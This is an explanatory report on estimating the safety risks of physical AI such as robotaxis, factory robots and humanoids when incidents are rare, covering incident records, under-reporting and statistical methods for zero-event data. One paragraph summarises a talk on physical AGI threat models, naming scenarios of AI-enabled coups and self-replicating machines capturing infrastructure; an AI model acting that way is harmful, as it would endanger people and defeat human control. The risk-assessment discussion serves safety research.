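# How to judge the safety risks of deployed physical AI when incidents are rare

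## What is physical AI, and why is there so little evidence about its risks?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world through its own machinery. Examples include robotaxis, drones, warehouse vehicles and humanoid robots. A chatbot that persuades a person to move something doesn't count, because the person does the moving. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the safety research group Convergent Robotics, use the term for systems that act with a degree of autonomy and have at least one actuator, meaning a motor, gripper or other part that produces movement or force. Other researchers call much the same thing "embodied AI", including Perlo, Robey and colleagues in *Embodied AI* (2025), a review of its risks and the laws that bear on them.

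A long accident record would make it fairly easy to judge how dangerous a physical AI system is. Insurers use such records to set premiums for ordinary cars. Most kinds of physical AI have no long accident record, so forecasters and safety researchers have to work with less evidence.

### The machines now in use

Factory robots are the longest-established kind. About 5 million were operating in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Perlo and colleagues point out that many industrial machines lack autonomy, and an arm that repeats one programmed weld behind a fence fails the second condition above. So 5 million is an upper limit on how many factory robots count as physical AI, and probably far above the true number.

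For other robots, the federation publishes sales figures. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), which reproduces the federation's release, reports 2025 sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots, 8,400 surgical robots and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and cover one year, so they don't show the size of the whole market or how many robots are in use. Surgical robots again raise the question of autonomy, because most of them follow the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Neither release covers drones, and a total count would help little because it would combine hobby aircraft that people steer with weapons that can select a target on their own.

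Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It aimed to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Other companies also run robotaxis, so the world total is higher.

Humanoids are the newest kind, and estimates of how many have been shipped differ widely. IDC, a research firm, counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of another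 Chinese industry federation put the country's shipments above 40,000, as 廖 reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), but the federation did not disclose its method. The estimates may differ partly because some counts leave out smaller robots. The federation's 2025 figure of about 7,000, for example, includes only machines taller than 140 centimetres. Shipped robots are also not necessarily in use. 廖 notes that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, and that customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped machines by the end of the year.

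Many of the newer machines run on a robot foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on varied data that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Older robots needed a separate program for each task. To build a foundation model, developers usually start with a model that already relates pictures to language. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, so that when it receives a camera image and an instruction such as "clear the table", it produces the kind of movement the person made. In one design, the vision-language-action model, the model controls the robot by predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Other designs leave the fine movements to a separate module. One example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Alt and colleagues say performed impressively in unfamiliar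 kitchens and bedrooms. Owners can ask such robots to do things their makers never tried, but Alt and colleagues also note that models trained on large, diverse robot datasets still do worse with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings.

### How to state a risk

An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a warehouse robot drops a crate on a worker's foot, that is an incident; if the crate lands on empty floor where people often walk, it is a near miss. Severity is the degree of harm, from a bruise to many deaths. Exposure is how much the system was used while incidents were being counted, measured in miles, hours or tasks. The rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure.

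The right measure of exposure depends on whose risk is being measured. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and nearly half the miles it now drives there carry no passenger, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). If three passengers had been injured that month, the rate would be about two per million rides, which is useful to someone deciding whether to ride. Rides would be the wrong unit for pedestrians, because an empty car can hit a person as easily as a full one. Dividing all pedestrian injuries by only the miles driven with passengers would make the cars look nearly twice as dangerous to pedestrians as they are.

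A rate is also specific to an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather, tasks and the people present. For example, miles driven on dry city streets are poor evidence of how safely a vehicle drives in snow.

When counts are low, analysts need some way to combine them with what they already had reason to believe. A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before new evidence comes in, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Take a hospital that buys a robot to carry meals. From experience with similar machines, its safety officer thinks the robot is equally likely to be a good one, which drops one tray in 100, or a poor one, which drops one in ten. The robot then makes 20 trips without a drop. A good robot would manage that with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, and a poor one with probability 0.90^20,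 or about 0.12. So the posterior probability that the robot is good is

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.87

and the officer's estimate of the chance of a drop on the next trip falls from 5.5% to about 2.2%.

Some of the officer's remaining uncertainty is about whether the robot is good or poor, and more trips would reduce it. After 50 trips without a drop, the probability that the robot is a poor one is below 1%. The rest is chance variation, so even an officer who knew the robot was good could not say whether the next tray would fall. Whole fleets vary by chance too. If a fleet's true rate implies four injuries a year on average, and the injuries happen independently, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, gives about a 9% chance of a year with one injury or none and an 11% chance of a year with seven or more. If a year of the first kind were followed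 by one of the second, the fleet would appear to have become much less safe even though its true injury rate had not changed.

The officer's calculation allowed for only two kinds of robot. It gave zero prior probability to a robot that carries trays perfectly on dry floors but fails when the floor has just been mopped, and no number of trips over dry floors can raise that probability above zero.

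### Why the record is thin

Many fleets are small. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Even a fair-sized deployment accumulates hours slowly. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, has placed 100 robots in ASDA supermarkets as shopping guides, and Gasgoo reports that the model can work more than ten hours a day. At ten hours every day, 100 robots would accumulate 365,000 hours in a year. If such a robot seriously injured someone once in a million hours, the average wait for a case would be almost three years. The useful exposure may be even smaller, because the International Federation of Robotics says that current uses of humanoids often require a person to steer the machine remotely, and those hours are evidence about the person as much as about the software.

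Severe events may also be rare, and the rarer they are, the longer it takes to observe one. If a death happens once in 100 million hours, the supermarket robots would take about 274 years on average to produce one case. A fleet a hundred times as large would take less than three years. Fleets may well grow that much, since IDC projects more than 750,000 humanoid shipments by 2030, but the evidence would then come from exposing many more people before anyone knows how often deaths occur.

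Adding up hours assumes that the machine stays the same, but it often changes. A developer can replace a robot's software overnight, and an update that improves its grip may also change how the arm moves near someone's face. With monthly updates, the 365,000 hours are split among twelve software versions, with about 30,000 hours each. Pooling them assumes that no update made the robot less safe, while counting only the latest version leaves very little data. Perlo and colleagues raise the related problem that existing methods of safety testing do not suit machines that keep learning while in use.

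The work these machines do is also changing. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics. The firm expects more pilot projects in services and industry to become mass deployments in the second half of the year. Operating hours on a stage provide little evidence about safety beside a production line, and even less about safety when lifting a patient out of bed. Alt and colleagues add that the safety of self-driving cars centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact. Safety therefore cannot be defined as avoiding contact for a robot that has to touch things and people.

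Some events are never recorded. A shop may log a customer's bruise as an ordinary fall, and a company has little reason to publish its near misses. If an analyst knows only that between a tenth and nine tenths of injuries get reported, the true rate is uncertain by a factor of nine, even before accounting for chance variation. The number of machines is also uncertain. Ten injuries among the humanoids of early 2026 would mean one per 1,900 machines by the lowest count above and one per 4,000 by the highest.

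The last cause is that some harms have no precedent. Alt and colleagues imagine a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, and an automated laboratory that accidentally makes and releases a hazardous compound. Existing safety standards, they argue, deal only with immediate harm on impact, which covers neither case. There is plenty of research on how such systems can fail. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers about attacks and defences, and traces how an error in perception can pass into planning and then into movement. Such research shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because laboratory attacks come with no record of how many hours of ordinary use pass without one. Deliberate trials could fill some of the gap, but they are slow and expensive, and many dangerous situations cannot ethically be staged with real people.

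### Three problems that need different methods

How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Common minor harms, such as dropped loads, scraped paint and bruises, are the easiest to assess because they happen often enough for a few months of accurate counting to give a usable rate. Most of the work is getting people to report events and measuring exposure properly.

Rare severe harm of a known kind is harder to assess. Engineers understand a good deal about how fatal collisions happen, but a fleet may run for years without one. Analysts then have to use other evidence, such as near misses, tests or the record of similar machines. They can estimate deaths as a fixed fraction of minor bumps only if the two have the same causes. A robot that gets better at avoiding light contact in a corridor may be just as likely as before to misjudge a staircase while carrying a person.

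When a type of harm has never been seen, there are no incidents to count and often no agreement on what to count. A clean record is weak evidence of safety from such harm, since robots cannot have caused harm through an ability they do not yet have. Machines that share software also do not fail independently. One flaw or successful attack could affect thousands of cars at once, and years of uneventful driving would have given little warning.

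Benjamin Alt, technical director of the University of Bremen's AICOR Institute for Artificial Intelligence, discussed harms of this last kind in a talk to the group Safe AI Germany on 15 April 2026. He spoke about "physical AGI", meaning AI of general ability that acts through machines, and his scenarios ranged from AI-enabled coups to self-replicating machines capturing infrastructure. In a summary of the talk, *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI* (Safe AI Germany, 2026), Alt wrote that frontier models already run on robots and autonomous weapons, but "we do not yet have good epistemics", or ways of forming and checking beliefs, for the resulting risks. He thought that a shortage of empirical evidence was holding up progress. The summary proposed tests on real hardware to find out which threats are near, which are far and which everyone has missed.

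This is too sweeping as a verdict on all of physical AI. The announcement itself acknowledges that roboticists have decades of safety experience, and Alt and colleagues regard self-driving cars as the branch with the best-established safety methods. But those methods were designed for collisions, and it is unclear how much of them applies to general-purpose machines. Alt and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic" with respect to the larger dangers, meaning that researchers have not settled which questions to ask, let alone how to answer them. Hardware tests would help in part, by showing what a robot can do. But how often it will do harm around people, and whether someone will deliberately make it do so, also depend on facts outside the laboratory.

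## What do incident records show, and what do they miss?

Official records already exist for some of the harms robots cause. The longest-running in the United States cover deaths and injuries at work. Their designers did not have robots in mind, so researchers have to pick out the robot cases from records about machinery in general.

### Robots at work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. The cases come from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census does not rely on employers alone, and it probably includes most deaths involving factory machinery. Its coding system has no category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless",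 then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search would have missed any description that mentioned only a "machine", and Layne thinks the count may be too low.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as a robot death. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research body where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne's count covers two more years but is a third lower. Since both figures come from the same institute, Layne probably used a stricter test of whether a robot was involved.

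Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths, and in 32 cases the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne notes that most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, many of which would not count as physical AI.

Even simple trends in these data are hard to interpret. Descriptions from the second half of the period mention maintenance in 73% of deaths, against 42% in the first half, but this may reflect fuller descriptions rather than more dangerous maintenance. The later descriptions also name the type of robot more often (91%, compared with 53% earlier). Deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year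 to 400,000. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but the census doesn't record how many robots were in use or how many hours people spent near them.

Federal injury records come from employers under the authority of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), who must report amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. They recommended guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, and measures to limit finger amputations once a robot has touched someone. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, the reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories because the rest run their own schemes. The reports leave out Michigan, which ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study.

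Ohio's state insurance fund for injured workers has far more cases than the federal reports. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the fund's claims by keyword, reviewed 2,399 candidates by hand and kept 1,076. That is about 54 a year from one state, compared with about ten a year in the federal reports. Much of the gap comes from the fund's lower threshold for including an injury, since 85% of the Ohio claims involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Claims from six people left permanently unable to work made up about half of the $8.3 million in costs, and one claim was for a death.

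"Robot-related" is also a broad label in the Ohio data. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, which includes straining one's back while lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases the robot was not powered. Using all 1,076 claims to estimate how often robots hit people would therefore give much too high a figure. The claim descriptions are short, and in 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. They classed only 34 claims as involving autonomous or automatic robots.

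Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, which is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Claims would also have fallen if fewer people worked beside robots, or if more large firms had left the state fund to insure themselves.

Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. That is nearly five times the 77 in the OSHA reports, but it doesn't show that Korean robots are more dangerous, because the two counts aren't matched for definitions or exposure.

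### Robots in surgery

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database, MAUDE, of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used language-processing software to analyse the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, puts the total at 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures in that time, so these reports, unlike the workplace records, can be used to calculate a rate. From 2007 on, there were on average 83.4 reported injuries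 or deaths per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200.

This is a rate of reports, and it could overstate or understate the rate of harm caused by robots. Hospitals may not report every incident, but patients also sometimes die in surgery for reasons unrelated to the equipment, and a report to MAUDE does not establish that the device was at fault. The reported rate in heart, chest, head and neck surgery was 2.2 times the rate in gynaecology and urology, where robots were more common. Surgeons may have had less practice with robots in the first group, but those operations are also more complex, and the reports don't show how much each factor contributed.

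The most common specific failure, at 14.7% of reports, was pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient. Electrical arcing made up 10.5%, instruments activating unintentionally 8.6%, and system and software errors only 5%. Hardware failures also made up most of the later reports on hip replacements. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in the reports for 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. A surgeon controls most of these machines directly, so we can learn a lot about instruments from these figures but little about what happens when software controls the movement.

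### Humanoids and public databases

There seems to be no comparable duty to report accidents with humanoids, and what is publicly known comes almost entirely from the press. In the clearest report of an injury, a Unitree G1 humanoid swung its arm during a dance routine and injured a child at a festival in China's Shanxi Province in March 2026 (Lim, 2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*).

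In a case that became public that June, a second G1 kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. He had leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. The boy crouched in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. OSHA's threshold would exclude this case, while an insurance fund would include it if someone had claimed for a doctor's visit. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". If so, a log of malfunctions would omit the kick. The kick was also part of a programmed routine, so it is poor evidence about robots that choose their own movements.

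Lim also mentions a robot at a sports event in China that left its track and ran into a spectator, with no reported injury. Other well-known clips show only damage to a machine. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks while training for a competition in August 2026. Despite the word "death" in the title, this incident should be counted as damage to a robot.

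None of these reports describes a person's death, and no death caused by a humanoid appears to be on public record. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because journalists choose stories for reasons other than severity, including whether there is a good video. The Xinjiang kick reached readers in South Korea, the United States and Poland within about two days. In Poland, Kowal (2026) used it in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* to call for a new debate on humanoid safety. The Shanxi injury got one sentence in Lim's article. An accident in a closed factory with no camera running might get no coverage.

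Public incident databases partly inherit this problem. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from anyone and leans heavily on news stories. The Machine Record, a register of accidents with robots and other automated machines, accepts a case if it has a document from a regulator or court, or news reports from two independent websites. One of its entries, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, rests on a single OSHA document about a 2019 accident in which an employee entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser, closed the safety door and was hit by the arm. The sourcing rule keeps out hoaxes, but also minor injuries that nobody wrote about, such as a bruise in a supermarket. Nobody has to report to either database, so their totals count only the cases that came to light, and a rising total may only mean that more people are looking.

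### How ten injuries can imply very different risks

Under-reporting can be severe even where reporting is compulsory. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that up to 70% of occupational injuries are missing from administrative databases.

Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots in hospitals, and its records show ten injuries in a year. The robots might work one hour a day, for a total of 365,000 hours, or ten hours a day, for 3.65 million. Staff might report every injury, or only 30% of them, in which case the true number is about 33. The injuries per million hours would then be:

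| | One hour a day | Ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report every injury | 27 | 2.7 |
| Staff report 30% of injuries | 91 | 9.1 |

The highest figure is 33 times the lowest. If people pushing trolleys by hand caused 20 injuries per million hours, the same ten recorded injuries could mean that the robots are seven times safer than the trolleys or more than four times as dangerous. Chance adds less uncertainty, because a count of ten is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 5 to 18, a factor of less than four. The company would therefore learn more from checking its usage logs and asking nurses about unreported injuries than from waiting another year for more cases.

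### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

If two organisations record injuries separately, the overlap between their lists can give an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Say that a city's hospitals record 60 robot injuries and an insurer records 40, with 20 on both lists. The insurer has a third of the hospitals' cases. If it also has a third of all the cases in the city, its 40 must be a third of the total:

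60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The lists contain 80 different injuries between them, which leaves about 40 that neither recorded.

The formula holds only when being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other, and serious injuries tend to end up on both. Suppose there are 50 serious injuries and 200 minor ones, and each list contains 80% of the serious cases and 10% of the minor ones. Each list then has 60 cases, and the two would typically share 34, of which 32 are serious. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 34, or about 106, when the true total is 250.

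If the lists record severity, an analyst can estimate each group's total separately and get the right answers, 50 and 200. But the second estimate depends on only two shared cases. With one shared case it would have been 400, and with three, 133.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If an analyst in the first example failed to match five of the 20 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 120 to 160. Matches are easy to miss when a publisher has removed names and exact dates to protect privacy.

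The method also fails when one list draws on the other. The Machine Record uses OSHA documents and the census of workplace deaths uses news stories, so some overlap is built in, which would make the records look more complete than they are. The method also can't reveal injuries that neither list could have included. For example, hospital and insurer records would both miss a visitor who goes home hurt without telling anyone.

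### A record designed for a new technology

The US government has built one reporting system around a kind of physical AI. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. It applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving under the conditions they were designed for, and to "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert. A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it. Because the order defines the technology, researchers can find these crashes without the keyword searches they still need for factory robots.

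The third and latest amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out its terms. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes where a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle did the hitting. Companies must report even unverified allegations, whether from a customer, a lawsuit or the news. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems.

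The NHTSA order is much better than the robot records in its definitions and speed, but it still has no exposure figure because companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted more data, but NHTSA declined to add mileage because it considers the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a programme for comparing companies. That is reasonable for an agency that can demand mileage when it opens an investigation, but outsiders who want a crash rate have to find the mileage elsewhere. NHTSA also declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies.

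NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, explains another way crash counts can mislead. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain, so it may report more crashes without having more. This is mainly a problem for Level 2 cars, which are mostly privately owned. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. An outside researcher looking for a cause would want those fields most.

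The 2025 amendment reduced the paperwork but made the statistics less informative. Companies no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one, so the new rule alone could explain a fall in the count after June 2025. Companies with no crashes used to confirm this every month. Now they send nothing, so an outsider can't tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them, although NHTSA does check the reports against police records, complaints and the news. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the consultation may revisit what companies have to report.

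## How much can be learned from a period with few or no accidents?

Even a complete and honest record may include none of the most serious accidents. Suppose a company's robots have worked 20 million hours in shops and warehouses without killing anyone, and nobody disputes the record. The true death rate is almost certainly above zero, and 20 million hours may have been too short for a death to occur. But the record does limit how high the rate could plausibly be.

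### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a death in any one hour. Assume that p never changes and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance of one hour without a death is 1 − p, and the chance of n such hours in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the company must have been. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would have given the company less than a 5% chance of its clean record. The limit is the value at which

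(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications in more than 30 patients. For shorter runs, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, applies this formula to laboratory trials. A robot that completes a task 20 times out of 20 may still fail up to 13.9% of the time, and 50 trials without a failure lower the limit only to 5.8%.

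For the company's fleet, the limit is 3 divided by 20 million, or 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours. If the fleet grew until it worked 2 billion hours a year, that rate would mean 300 deaths a year.

A 95% confidence bound like this one means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. The bound is also not a best estimate. For that, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, proposes 2/(5n), a formula meant to keep the largest expected error small. It gives 40 deaths a year for the expanded fleet.

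Quigley and colleagues also use their formula to judge whether a change has made things safer, but this use can mislead. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures has seen none in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. But a hospital with exactly the national rate would have no preventable deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time. The formula would give an estimate below 1% after any run of more than 40 patients without a preventable death, whether or not the new procedures worked.

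### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

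Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The distances are so large because it takes many deaths to distinguish a small difference in rates from chance variation. Laboratory tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 trials of each robot to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

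Less severe events are much easier to study. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it would take 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash to show the same for reported crashes. But real cars do crash, and showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

These figures depend on the confidence level and assumptions used. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level about 64 million fatality-free miles would be enough. But Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the mileage low. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

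Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. On a safety engineers' mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called this calculation "just silly" and asked why the fleet should be so small. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass use. Robotaxi companies have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but only by putting the cars into service.

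Strigini compared this with aviation. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator approving a new type can't yet tell whether that type is one of the few that will kill many passengers before engineers find the design fault.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Long before self-driving cars, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, which was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They modeled an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate as treating all rates as equally plausible. After this observer sees the software run for a time t without failing, the chance, for them, that it will run for at least another t without failing is only 50%.

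For the robots, this means an even chance of a death in the next 20 million hours of work, which the expanded fleet would complete in less than four days.

An observer with a strong prior opinion could reach a stronger conclusion, but the testing would contribute little to it. Littlewood and Strigini considered software that had to have at least a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that had passed a 1,000-hour test without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test must have put it at about 46% before, so the test added only about four percentage points.

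Continued testing and fixing is another possible way to justify a strong opinion that a system is reliable, but its returns diminish. In data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

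Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is supposed to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

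Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 uses, all three fail together only once in a trillion. But experiments showed that different teams make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli added that no experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Two robot foundation models trained on similar recordings could also easily fail in the same situations.

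How much reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the state of knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although later writers often cited the 1993 argument as if it set one. Cheaper computers had already made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers were right. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

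### How the choice of prior changes the answer

Two analysts who start from different priors will usually reach similar estimates if there are hundreds of accidents on record, but they may not if there are none. Many analysts try to avoid this problem by using a "noninformative" prior, one meant to express no opinion, but there are several to choose from. The uniform prior treats all values of the hourly chance of death, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and near 1, using a formula that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the probability itself or, say, its logarithm.

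The table shows how many deaths a year each implies for the fleet with 20 million clean hours, once that fleet works 2 billion hours a year. The last row uses a prior based on experience with similar machines. That prior has the same weight as having already seen half a death in 50 million hours.

| Prior | Expected deaths a year | Upper limit with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 300 |
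| Jeffreys | 50 | 192 |
| Similar machines | 14 | 55 |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three. Compared with the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior halves the expected number of deaths using the same data on the robots. In the last row, most of the reassurance comes from the prior, which would give 20 expected deaths and an upper limit of 77 even if the fleet had done no work.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that noninformative priors are a poor choice when nothing has happened yet. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the event happens more than half the time, which nobody believes about a serious drug reaction or a death caused by a robot. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent, a substance that shows up on X-rays, without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions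 in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 5% chance that the new one was more than five times as dangerous, gives 0.11%.

This sixteenfold reduction is only as reliable as the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. A robot company could get an equally large reduction for a humanoid in a nursing home by using the record of its caged factory arms as a prior, but with much less justification.

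Winkler and colleagues also warn that an input that looks cautious can lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When the false-alarm rate was set using the rule of three, the calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. That rate was high, which made her result look more likely to be a false alarm. With a prior based on what experts knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, an engineer who used a high false-alarm rate out of caution could dismiss a robot's first warning of a real fault.

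### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible death rate, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "I am 80% confident that the robot meets its design goal." Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such statements. The assessor considers every prior that fits them, updates each one on the evidence, and reports the least favourable result. As the assessor adds more detail about the prior, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

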